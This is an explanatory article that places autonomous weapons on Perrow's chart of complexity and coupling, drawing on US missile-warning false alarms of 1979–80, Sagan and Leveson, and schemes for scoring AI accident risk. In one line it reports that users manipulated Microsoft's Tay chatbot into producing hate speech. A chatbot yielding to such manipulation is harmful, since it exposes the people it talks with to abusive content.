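# Where autonomous weapon networks fall on Perrow's chart of complexity and coupling

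## How does Perrow's chart sort systems by accident risk?

Normal accident theory tries to explain why some technologies remain open to serious accidents however carefully people design and run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of reactors, chemical works, aircraft, ships, dams, mines and spacecraft. The theory centres on a chart with two axes, one running from linear to complex interactions and the other from loose to tight coupling. Perrow thought systems that combined complex interactions with tight coupling would have accidents that no amount of training or extra safety equipment could rule out.

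Other writers have since applied the theory well beyond industrial plants. Paul Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written at the think tank Center for a New American Security, applies it to autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. Whether such weapons belong in the highest-risk corner of Perrow's chart depends on how complex and how tightly coupled they are.

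### Interactive complexity

Perrow starts from the fact that parts fail. A valve sticks, someone misreads a label, or a supplier sends the wrong bolt. One failure seldom matters much, because designers expect it and provide a backup. Failures are more dangerous when two or more interact in a way that nobody planned for. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways that are unplanned, hidden or not understood in time.

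A linear interaction, by contrast, either follows the expected sequence or is plainly visible when it falls outside that sequence. Perrow's example of the second kind is a crane operator who sees that his load is about to drop onto a boiler. Nobody on the site is puzzled about what will happen next. "Complex" also does not mean large or sophisticated. Perrow classes universities as complex and pharmaceutical production as linear, even though making pharmaceuticals is far from simple.

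Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* lists eight features of complex systems, each paired with its opposite. Some of the examples below are his, and others come from the household.

| Mark of a complex system | Linear opposite | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Spatial segregation | A bundle of wires runs behind the coffee maker on an airliner |
| Common-mode connections (one part serves several others) | Dedicated connections | One heat exchanger links two cooling circuits, and its failure upsets both |
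| Interconnected subsystems | Segregated subsystems | A chemical plant warms one stage of its process with waste heat from another |
| Limited substitutions | Easy substitutions | A power station's turbine needs highly purified water, so tap water will not do |
| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops | A microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl |
| Multiple and interacting controls | Single-purpose, segregated controls | Someone opens the kitchen tap and the shower upstairs turns scalding |
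| Indirect information | Direct information | Reactor operators without a gauge for the coolant level infer it from other readings |
| Limited understanding | Extensive understanding | Engineers know that a chemical process works without fully knowing why |

The coffee maker case is a real accident in which a fault in the galley affected the brakes, a connection galley designers don't think about. Collins quotes the account in *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*. An airliner was at 35,000 feet over Iowa at night when some wires behind the coffee maker chafed. Chafed wires would normally cause a small short circuit and blow a fuse, but one of these shorted to the coffee maker, and the much larger current burned the insulation off the neighbouring wires. A circuit breaker failed to trip, and the warning lights stayed dark. The crew landed overweight, without landing flaps or reverse thrust,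 and the brakes caught fire and failed. The plane ran off the end of the runway, and everyone climbed out.

Most interactions are linear even in a highly complex system. Perrow treats complexity as a matter of degree, and says that strictly speaking only interactions are complex or linear, while systems have more or fewer of each kind. Dick Piccard's *Book Review* (2011), a course text at Ohio University, gives rough figures: the systems most prone to trouble may have 90 per cent linear interactions and safer ones 99 per cent, which makes complex interactions ten times as common in the first group. Every system has some complex interactions, because weather, ground and water affect many parts at once.

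### Tight coupling

Coupling determines whether people have time to work out a confusing failure before it does much harm. In a tightly coupled system, there is little slack between parts, so a change in one quickly and unavoidably changes others. In a loosely coupled system, people have enough time, spare resources or alternative methods to absorb or correct a failure. Measured in time, slack is the time available for a correction minus the time the correction takes. If a tank will overflow in ten minutes and a worker needs three to reach the valve and close it, the slack is seven minutes. If the tank will overflow in two minutes, the slack is negative, and even a skilled worker can't prevent the overflow.

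Perrow gives six marks of tight coupling:

- **Delays in processing are not possible.** A chemical reaction goes at its own pace, while a letter can lie in a sorting office overnight.
- **Sequences are invariant.** A student must pass introductory chemistry before the advanced course, though she can take her general requirements in almost any order.
- **Only one method reaches the goal.** A hydroelectric dam offers few ways to make power. A carmaker can change materials or buy in the gearbox.
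- **Supplies, equipment and personnel have little slack.** A restaurant with one oven and one cook stops serving when either breaks down.
- **Buffers and redundancies are deliberate.** A reactor has emergency coolant pumps because somebody thought of them years before.
- **Substitutions are limited and designed in.** An airliner whose captain collapses has the co-pilot the designers provided for. A university can find another lecturer.

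The last two marks concern what people can improvise. In loosely coupled systems, people often find a fix that nobody planned. Perrow thinks this makes designers lazy, because they count on such luck and leave out quite obvious safety devices. In tightly coupled systems, such fixes are rare but do occur. At Three Mile Island, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool a core. One failed rather quickly, but the other ran for days.

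Perrow's lists of traits for complexity and coupling both include limited substitution. A system with few replacements therefore ranks higher on both axes, which makes the axes less independent than the chart suggests.

### The four quadrants

Crossing the axes gives four quadrants, into which Perrow sorted about two dozen kinds of organisation and technology by his own judgement. A selection:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
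|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, trade schools, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms, mining |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can see what is happening but may be unable to stop it, because they cannot isolate the failed part from its neighbours. Warning time saves lives downstream. The failure of the Vaiont dam in Italy killed 3,000 people, who had no warning. When the Teton dam failed in the United States, people had a few hours' warning and only a few died.

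Perrow places the assembly line among linear, loosely coupled systems because a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and there is room to recover. His placement is open to argument, since some factories fit it while others are tightly coupled. Piccard uses the assembly line to illustrate why tight coupling can be efficient in a linear system, since the line must react promptly to a fault or turn out a long run of defective goods.

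Universities are full of unexpected interactions and even value them. They survive these interactions because almost everything can wait. Another dean can fill in for an absent one, and a committee can retract a mistaken decision or put it off. PSNet's *Normal Accidents*, a summary from a US health agency, describes many health care organisations as complex by Perrow's definition but only hospitals as tightly coupled, so coupling alone puts hospitals in a different quadrant.

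A nuclear plant has hidden interactions, like a university, and leaves little time to correct failures, like a dam. Perrow put nuclear weapons accidents and military early warning in the same quadrant. The quadrants are not very informative near the middle of the chart. Perrow describes mining as fairly loosely coupled and a bit more complex than linear, with gases taking unforeseen paths through shafts and tunnels, and he acknowledges that mines share features of both kinds of system.

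### Three Mile Island

The accident that prompted the theory began on 28 March 1979, probably with a leak of about a cup of water from a seal. In Piccard's account, the leak seems to have caused a false control signal, and two pumps stopped in the circuit that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling water. Emergency pumps started as designed, but both were pumping against valves that had been shut since maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have alerted the operators.

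The reactor then shut itself down, but nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat long after a shutdown. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened to release it. The valve should have closed again, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed that the signal to close had been sent, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Those four failures took thirteen seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to discover the shut valves, and the relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes, venting about a third of the core's cooling water. Meanwhile, the operators made matters worse by cutting back the emergency injection of water. They did this because a reading suggested that a tank was about to overfill, which they had been trained to prevent. Over half the core melted, and Perrow believes all of it could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived fresh about two hours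 into the accident.

Three of the four failures had happened before, according to *Accidents, Normal*, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could have handled any one of them easily. But because the system was complex, they couldn't readily see that they had four problems, none of which their instruments showed plainly. Because it was also tightly coupled, the hot fuel left them too little time to work this out.

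### What "normal" means

Perrow calls an accident a system accident, or normal accident, when several failures interact in a way that nobody anticipated. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an expected sequence. The two types differ in whether designers and properly trained operators could have foreseen how the failures would combine, not in the number of broken parts or the amount of damage.

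Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because the possibility of them is built into the system, not because they are frequent. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he writes. System accidents are by far the rarer kind. Piccard cites Perrow's estimate that American nuclear power produces about 3,000 event reports a year, a tenth of them for accidents in Perrow's sense, meaning damage to at least a whole subsystem. Perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of those accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, are system accidents. As far as Piccard knew, the industry's accidents had harmed very few people and nobody outside the plants.

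Component failures happen in the dangerous quadrant too. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a piece of sheet metal tore loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. The metal was a safety device that an advisory committee had insisted on, and it did not appear on the blueprints. Perrow still classes the accident as a component failure.

Perrow also judges that several famous disasters resulted from large, avoidable mistakes and were not true system accidents. They include the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Chernobyl explosion, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill and the gas release at Bhopal in India, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The worst catastrophes are therefore not necessarily the kind of accident the chart is about. A system in the complex, tightly coupled quadrant is exposed to that kind of accident, but its position doesn't show how likely one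 is. The number of deaths depends on other things, such as how much poison is in the tank, which way the wind blows and who lives nearby. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in 20 years that had the potential of Bhopal, but the other conditions for such a disaster never occurred together.

### Central or local control

Perrow argues that good management can do only so much for a system that is both tightly coupled and complex, because its operators must follow procedure exactly and also know when to abandon it. Tight coupling calls for central control, since events move fast through a fixed sequence, only the top of the organisation sees the whole system, and an operator who tries something no one has analysed may wreck it. Complexity calls for decentralised control, because only the people closest to the equipment have a chance of making sense of a strange combination of small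 faults, and they need the freedom to act on what they see.

The accident at Three Mile Island happened even though the operators followed the procedure. Perrow found that risky organisations generally favoured central control and neglected the advantages of local control, though he conceded that an immediate response from the centre sometimes helped. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient. Engineers he encountered in the American space programme proposed giving machines as many human tasks as possible. Such automation acts quickly, but it acts on what its designers foresaw, and system accidents involve events they did not foresee.

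### How systems move

A system's position on Perrow's chart can change. He thinks many systems began as complex and tightly coupled and became less so as people learned to run them. His main example is air traffic control, where controllers had less room for error until separation rules and narrow routes became technically feasible. Greater distance between aircraft gives people more time to notice a stray plane or a controller's mistake before two planes meet. Dedicated lanes also keep apart flights that don't need to interact. Airways ended up near the middle of the chart.

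A system can also move towards the complex, tightly coupled quadrant within hours. In 1967 the captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* had to catch high water at his port in Wales or wait five days for the next chance, so he took the passage through the Scilly Islands to save about six hours. He met fishing boats, could not turn when he wanted to, and lost more time because the helm was still on automatic. The ship spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow argues that commercial pressure had brought hazards closer together and used up the slack, which pushed the voyage towards that quadrant even though the ship's equipment had not changed.

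People also use up the extra safety margin that a safety device gives them. Ships once crept through fog or stopped. With radar, Collins notes, they kept up their speed, and as more ships did so, a new class of "radar-assisted" collisions appeared. Perrow's critics challenge him most on how far redesign can move a system on the chart. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper by safety researchers at MIT, calls his theory unnecessarily pessimistic.

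### Degrees of autonomy in weapons

Weapons designers can adjust slack by choosing how much of the decision to attack to leave to a person, an option most plant engineers lack. Scharre distinguishes three arrangements. A semi-autonomous machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval. A supervised autonomous machine carries on unless the person watching it intervenes. A fully autonomous machine works with nobody in a position to watch and intervene.

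A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or groups of targets, that a person has selected. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets using criteria that people wrote beforehand, and it counts as supervised if a person watches it and can stop it. Any of these weapons can cause an unintended engagement, which is an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack.

Official usage is close to this. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive governing autonomous weapons in the American forces, expressly includes supervised weapons in its definition, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update to the wording within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining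 Autonomy*. Usage outside the directive is looser. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) says people routinely conflate the categories.

The three arrangements mainly affect coupling, because they change how long a failing machine can carry on before someone corrects it. The label can still mislead. A steering wheel nominally makes the passenger in a self-driving car a supervisor, but Scharre calls it merely the illusion of control when the passenger is distracted in dense traffic at motorway speed. The arrangement doesn't determine how complex a machine is. A toaster works without supervision and is easy to understand, while a machine that asks permission at every step may be opaque to the person granting it.

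The same device can also change category without a change to its design. Scharre's example is a household thermostat, which runs fully autonomously while the owner is out, but becomes a supervised machine while the owner is monitoring it by phone and can adjust it.

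## Why did nuclear weapons and early warning land in the most accident-prone corner?

Perrow's chart has no entry for autonomous weapons, but three of its entries are military. "Nuclear weapons accidents" and "military early warning" are in the same quadrant as the nuclear plant. *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* also lists "military adventures", which is complex but loosely coupled, like a university. The chart has no units, so an entry's distance from a dividing line is only a rough guide.

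The two nuclear labels refer to different dangers. A nuclear weapons accident happens to the weapon itself, for example when a bomber crashes with bombs on board, and the worst outcome is an unplanned detonation. Early warning covers the satellites, radars, computers and command posts used to detect an attack, and the worst outcome is a war that begins because leaders believe a false report. Podvig (2025) draws a similar distinction in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. He considers events that could set off a chain of decisions more dangerous, because an accidental detonation probably would not lead to escalation in most cases.

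"Military adventures" presumably means expeditions and campaigns. A campaign produces plenty of surprises, but a commander can often halt an advance, call up reserves or withdraw. That slack would justify placing military adventures as more loosely coupled.

Perrow illustrates early warning with American false alarms from 1979 and 1980, in which command posts received reports of Soviet missile attacks. Officials have since declassified many documents about those alarms, which allow a closer check of where he placed early warning on the chart.

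### The American warning system

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by two senators whom the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee had asked to investigate, describes a system with two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detected the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and ground radars detected the missile itself some minutes later. RAND points out that either kind of sensor can give a false positive, so warning systems check whether an event appears on both. Something that causes a false positive on a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one on a radar at the same moment.

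Four command posts monitored the warning data. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, analysed it inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The others were Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the main radar for spotting submarine-launched missiles sent data directly to all four posts. NORAD also sent its own analysis to the other three, so officers there could compare two separate displays of the same attack.

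Sensors that can detect every launch also react to many other things, such as flocks of birds and atmospheric disturbances. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) describes how, in October 1960, the early warning system indicated a massive missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty after a radar in Greenland detected the rising moon.

Officers sorted such reports through three levels of conference call:

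- **Missile display conference.** Duty officers at the command posts compare what they see.
- **Threat assessment conference.** More senior people join, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and begin steps to protect the forces.
- **Missile attack conference.** The president joins.

Hart and Goldwater count 3,703 routine display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Only four threat assessment conferences took place in 1979 and 1980, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. One of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real missiles, which Soviet forces had fired in training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that one of the four missiles, fired from the Kuril Islands, had a projected path that included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

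Perrow thought that with so many warnings the system "probably has its responses worked out quite well", a milder judgement than his chart suggests. Warning officers dealt with false indications every day, while the operators at Three Mile Island faced a combination of faults they had never practised handling.

### A simulated attack on the live display

On 9 November 1979, screens at several command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a memorandum included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). A test scenario had entered the live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the display made no sense, because the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A threat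 assessment conference judged the warning false in under six minutes.

Software that simulated an attack was running as a test of NORAD's computers, and its output somehow crossed into the regular display. Press reports blamed someone for loading a training tape by mistake, which the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. People who knew the equipment could not fully explain how the data got through, so the alarm is a better example of interactive complexity than it would be if someone had loaded the wrong tape, a simple mistake with a predictable result.

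The test and the live warnings could mix because they shared equipment, which Perrow would call a common-mode connection. NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds.

Before anyone dismissed the alarm, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board. Perrow says a thousand Minuteman missiles also went on low-level alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for any nuclear forces.

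### A failed chip and a test message

The false alarms of 1980 began with a filler message that NORAD constantly sent to the other command posts to confirm that the lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A 46-cent chip in a machine that prepared messages for transmission began turning some of the zeros into 2s. According to Borning, the system used none of the standard methods for detecting such errors.

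The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, describes three incidents. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and nobody raised the alert. On 3 June, the display showed two missiles, then quickly 200. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Twelve minutes after the first false display, the Pentagon's screen also showed 200 missiles, and later 220 more that had supposedly already landed. Engineers then changed the software to catch the error, but the error got through again on 6 June, and the crews started their engines a second time.

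NORAD's staff could not see any of this. Their own display stayed clear because it received its data by another route, and they had no monitor for the outgoing messages. Perrow compares this with the misleading relief-valve light at Three Mile Island.

The response on 3 June created an interaction of its own. According to Hart and Goldwater, the duty officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference also triggered a fixed sequence of preparations elsewhere. In the Pacific, an airborne command post got ready for take-off, then left the ground even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack. It stayed up for several hours.

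NORAD later changed the format of the filler message, installed a display of outgoing messages and added an alarm for any transmission that reported missiles. It never got the suspect chip to fail again in tests.

### Minutes to spare

Officers doubted all three of the larger alarms almost at once but took longer to close them formally.

| Alarm | Time until officers recognised signs of error | Time until the formal all-clear |
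|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | 1 to 2 minutes | 6 to 8 minutes |
| 3 June 1980 | 2 to 3 minutes | 32 minutes |
| 6 June 1980 | 2 to 3 minutes | 17 minutes |

The 1979 figures are ranges because accounts differ. Brown put the all-clear at under six minutes, while *November 9, 1979*, a short entry on an Air Force history site, puts it at eight. For 3 June, Borning puts the end of the alert at 3 minutes and 12 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with the minute-by-minute account Brown sent Carter four days later.

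How much slack these times left depends on the attack. A missile from the Soviet Union takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, so an eight-minute check would leave about 22. A missile from a nearby submarine arrives much sooner. *Normal Accident Theory* (iang, 2004) quotes a summary of Perrow's book that gives ten minutes as the time for preparing a counterstrike to a submarine attack. Out of those ten minutes, the November 1979 check left about four by Brown's timing and two by the Air Force entry.

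Another false alarm, on 3 October 1979, left less time to check. A radar on the Pacific coast mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that William Odom, a military aide at the White House, wondered how to use the "four or five minutes" that remained. Had the missile been real, a six-minute check would have finished after it landed, leaving no slack.

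Bomber crews started their engines before officers had finished checking the warning, as SAC intended. Brown (1980) explains in *False Missile Alerts* that SAC kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air in the 1950s and 1960s. By 1980 the bombers waited on the ground, so their crews had to respond to any warning, however unlikely it looked, or risk losing the aircraft.

Warning and precaution were therefore tightly coupled, but the link between warning and attack was looser. Hart and Goldwater conclude that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980, because senior civilian and military leaders controlled many steps between starting an engine and sending a bomber to attack. Borning, who is more worried about computers in nuclear command, agrees about these alarms but adds that officers would be less ready to suspect a computer error during a crisis.

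The alarms also do not meet Perrow's definition of an accident, because they did not damage even a subsystem, but they had the ingredients of one. Hidden connections linked a test to a live display and a line check to about a hundred bomber crews, and the effects spread within two minutes.

### Sagan on the organisations

Perrow's explanation rests mostly on the structure of a technology. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, paid more attention to the organisations that run it. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he used accidents and near misses in American nuclear command to compare Perrow's theory with high reliability theory. The latter holds that training, learning from experience and a strong commitment to safety can keep hazardous systems safe.

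Nuclear command was a hard test for Perrow's theory, because few organisations had stronger reasons to prevent accidents and the absence of an accidental war seemed to support high reliability theory. If dangerous failures kept occurring even there, good intentions and discipline were probably not enough to prevent them. Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the record better.

*Accidents, Normal* credits Scott Sagan with developing two parts of normal accident theory, limited rationality and the conflict between group interests. People in a large, uncertain organisation cannot consider everything, so they may apply whatever solution is at hand when a problem comes up. The many groups within nuclear command also had their own aims, and safety came second to those aims, to pressure for output and to "macho" values. Training suffered, and people often learned nothing from accidents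 or drew the wrong lessons.

These additions make Perrow's theory more pessimistic. Perrow acknowledged that air traffic control had become safer as people learned to run it. If group interests hinder learning, a risky system may stay where it is on the chart for a long time.

Some of the evidence from 1979 and 1980 fits Sagan's argument well, most clearly the refusal to pay for a separate test computer. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors, blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt inadequate computers to NORAD's work. Senior officials did not tell Carter about the November alarm when it happened, and the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy* reproduces his handwritten complaint that this was "a serious mistake". Marshal Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed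 him. According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan complained that officials blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual and overlooked deeper faults in the design of the command system.

Other evidence fits less well. NORAD launched no fighters in June 1980, so it had apparently learned something from the November 1979 false alarm. It also obtained a separate test facility after all, and officials completed the approvals in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. Hart and Goldwater disliked how four Air Force commands shared responsibility for the warning system, but they found no evidence that this had contributed to the June alarms. But in 1985 GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that false reports had continued even though NORAD had tackled the known causes.

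Sagan later argued that redundancy can do more harm than good. The alarms only partly support him. The filler message was a safety check on the communication lines, but it shared a format and a transmitter with real warnings, so the faulty chip could turn it into a false report of an attack. The separate satellites and radars were also a form of redundancy, but they had their own path to the command posts, and officers used them to determine that the attack was not real.

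### Leveson on the engineering

Nancy Leveson, an MIT aeronautics professor who has worked on system safety for about 40 years, gives engineers more of the credit. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she writes that none of the false alarms led to a loss, mostly because designers took a very conservative approach.

Leveson's best example is the nuclear warhead. Designers guarded against accidental detonation with three principles. Isolation keeps stray electrical energy away from the detonators. Incompatibility makes the weapon respond only to a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. Inoperability means that in a fire or crash, some vital part stops working before the weapon can go off. The designers relied on simple mechanical devices and avoided software. Leveson notes that accidents such as those at Palomares in Spain and Thule in Greenland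 caused no nuclear detonation.

Leveson shares Perrow's concern with interactions. She argues that accidents now often involve parts that all work as specified. In one of her examples, a Navy pilot in a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile, as instructed. An antenna stood between the dummy and its target, so the software instead fired a live missile that was in a better position. Nothing had failed, and the pilot had made no mistake. Apparently nobody knew that the software could substitute one missile for another.

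Perrow would expect some interactions of this kind to remain after any redesign. Leveson thinks engineers can prevent many of them if they remove unnecessary complexity and analyse the system as a whole, including its managers and operators. For nuclear command, she would keep software to a minimum and rule out artificial intelligence, because nobody can yet show that it is trustworthy enough. She doubts that the Pentagon will be so restrained.

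Her explanation fits warheads much better than it fits the early warning system. Simple mechanical barriers make a weapon's behaviour easier to predict, which is a reason to place "nuclear weapons accidents" further towards the linear side than Perrow did. Sagan would probably object that the weapon is only one part of the system, and that the people who move, load and maintain it add complexity.

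The warning computers of 1979 and 1980 were hardly conservative in design, since a test could reach the live display and a vital message had no error check. After the June alarms, Brown told Carter that he had lost further confidence in the computer system. The conservative features were outside the computers, in the independent sensors, the direct lines to the command posts and the rule that only people could order an attack.

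### What the absence of accidental war can show

No false warning has started a nuclear war. Leveson can take that as evidence of good engineering, and Sagan can attribute it partly to luck. The record is also consistent with Perrow's theory, which predicts that system accidents are rare.

The absence of an accidental nuclear war since the moon alarm of 1960 counts against a very high yearly risk, but it cannot distinguish well between a risk of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. If the chance had been 1 per cent every year, the probability of getting through 65 years without a war would be 0.99 multiplied by itself 65 times, or about 52 per cent. With a yearly chance of 0.1 per cent it would be about 94 per cent, and with 5 per cent it would be under 4 per cent. The real chance has surely varied from year to year. Toton and Scouras, in *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System*, also warn that success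 in the Cold War would not establish the risk in a world with more nuclear powers.

The procedures for launching a nuclear attack are better evidence than the number of years without a nuclear war. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported several missile launches from the United States, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. Podvig's description of Soviet procedure suggests that a Soviet launch would still have required further steps, though Petrov is usually credited with preventing a nuclear war. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a preliminary command. After that, the General Staff would wait for confirmation of the attack, which it expected to come from nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

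A country that accepts it may lose many of its weapons in a real attack can wait for explosions before it responds, which gives it more time to discover that a warning is false. Launch on warning, under which missiles leave before the attacking warheads land, removes that slack. Bruce Blair, a critic of high nuclear alert levels, argued that American safeguards weakened in this way in the late 1970s, when planners adopted an option to launch while under attack. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data about a missile launch, although Podvig thinks the basic procedures have probably stayed the same.

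Where early warning falls on the coupling axis therefore depends heavily on what leaders plan to do with a warning. If they plan to wait for explosions before launching, it belongs near the middle, even though bomber crews may start their engines within two minutes. If they plan to launch on warning and submarines are close to the coast, it belongs near the top with the nuclear plant.

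## How can an autonomous weapon be scored on the two axes?

Perrow placed technologies on his chart by judgement, and most people who have applied it to autonomous weapons or AI have done the same. They usually argue that the technology is complex and tightly coupled, but they don't say how far along each axis it lies.

### Earlier placements

Scharre argues that nobody can map every way a complex weapon might interact with its own parts, its operators and its surroundings, especially when an enemy is looking for weaknesses. On coupling, he is mainly concerned with the time between a failure and its correction. A weapon that nobody can stop might go on attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and other weapons of the same type might have the same fault. But he thinks the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if people use them only in limited, controlled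 settings.

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, says autonomous weapons will likely be "both highly complex and very tightly coupled". Elsewhere it applies this only to "at least some" of them. Its case for complexity is stronger than its case for coupling. Many parts share connections, so operators may not know which one has failed, and a submersible or stealthy aircraft may be out of contact when something goes wrong. On coupling, the paper points out that many machine learning systems consist of a single network that is largely opaque once trained. Opacity makes a system hard to understand, which is a mark of complexity, but it doesn't show that the system lacks slack.

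Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, writes about AI in general. He concludes that emerging systems meet all the relevant criteria for normal accidents, and suspects that many applications are even more prone to them than nuclear power or aviation. He makes an exception for decisions that slow-moving institutions carry out. For example, a court that uses an algorithm in sentencing has some time to spot the algorithm's errors. He doesn't expect this exception to apply on a battlefield, where both sides gain from speed and have no common interest in safety.

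Only Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, add points to the chart itself, and their two points are for "Current AI" and "Future AI Models", not for a weapon. They class the AI of 2023 as complex but not tightly coupled, because few systems fed one model's output into another, but they expected the coupling to tighten. Reason's *Artificial Intelligence*, a magazine article, instead puts AI next to nuclear plants, space missions and DNA sequencing.

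These verdicts are not fully independent. UNIDIR, Scharre and Maas all cite a 2014 talk on complex systems by John Borrie, a disarmament researcher. Scharre and Borrie both attended the expert meeting behind UNIDIR's paper, Maas cites Scharre, and Bianchi and colleagues cite Maas.

Williams and Yampolskiy offer a scheme for scoring AI systems in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), but they don't score a weapon. In discussing weapons, they cite Stephanie Carvin's paper *Normal Autonomous Accidents* (2017) and argue that autonomous weapons make normal accidents more dangerous mainly because the potential harm is much greater, rather than because the weapons fail in new ways.

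### A scoring scheme for AI

The analyst first decides where to draw the lines between the AI, the system around it and the environment. Williams and Yampolskiy advise repeating the analysis with these lines in different places. The analyst then lists the AI's targets, meaning the things its output can affect. In a chemical plant, a target could be a valve, the flow through it or the reaction downstream.

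Four indicators then show whether a person could step in before an error does harm:

- Time delay is how long the AI's output takes to have a significant effect. A rough answer such as "seconds" or "hours" is enough.
- Observability runs from 0 for a black box to 5 for a system whose relevant workings are trivial to understand.
- Human attention is the number of hours a day an operator spends monitoring the AI when nothing seems wrong. If nobody monitors it regularly, the analyst records the time between checks.
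- Correctability runs from 0 for a failure that nobody can correct to 5 for one that is trivial to correct. It is high if an operator can switch the AI off without disruption or a backup can quickly take over.

If the delay is very short and either observability or attention is poor, Williams and Yampolskiy recommend extra oversight. If correctability is low and the system has to keep running, they recommend a backup that doesn't use AI.

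For each target, the analyst also estimates the worst damage a malicious person could do by controlling it, then rates coupling and interactions. A table adapted from Perrow's chart converts those two ratings into a risk of a system accident:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
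| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Other ratings cover the energy in the system, how far its use exceeds people's understanding of it, and traits of the AI such as its autonomy.

Williams and Yampolskiy use three grades of coupling because they think finer ones would probably be arbitrary. They also describe a scale from 1 to 5, but they use the three grades in their worked cases. They call the difference between linear and complex interactions ultimately subjective, since a process that confuses a beginner can become linear with experience.

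Their cases show that one machine can have several scores. A robot vacuum cleaner has a medium risk of a system accident for its movement and a low risk for its effect on the floor's cleanliness. The fictional computer HAL 9000 scores high for controlling the spaceship's life support and low for navigation. The only "catastrophic" rating goes to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016. Tay could do little physical damage, so the rating reflects its complexity and coupling rather than the number of people it might kill.

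Estimates of the worst damage can also be wrong. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated it at $200 for the vacuum cleaner, but their footnote describes a similar robot that became tangled in a sleeping woman's hair, and paramedics had to free her.

### Measurements in refineries and mining software

Safety researchers in other industries have tried to measure the axes more directly. Frederick Wolf modelled oil refineries as process units joined by pipes, with nodes where pipes meet and where operators control flow, pressure and temperature. His index of complexity was the maximum number of states a refinery could be in. This number grows quickly as parts are added. Ten valves that can each be open or shut have 1,024 possible combinations, and twenty have more than a million. Sammarco reports in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* that Wolf found more accidental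 releases, fires and explosions at refineries that were highly complex and tightly coupled.

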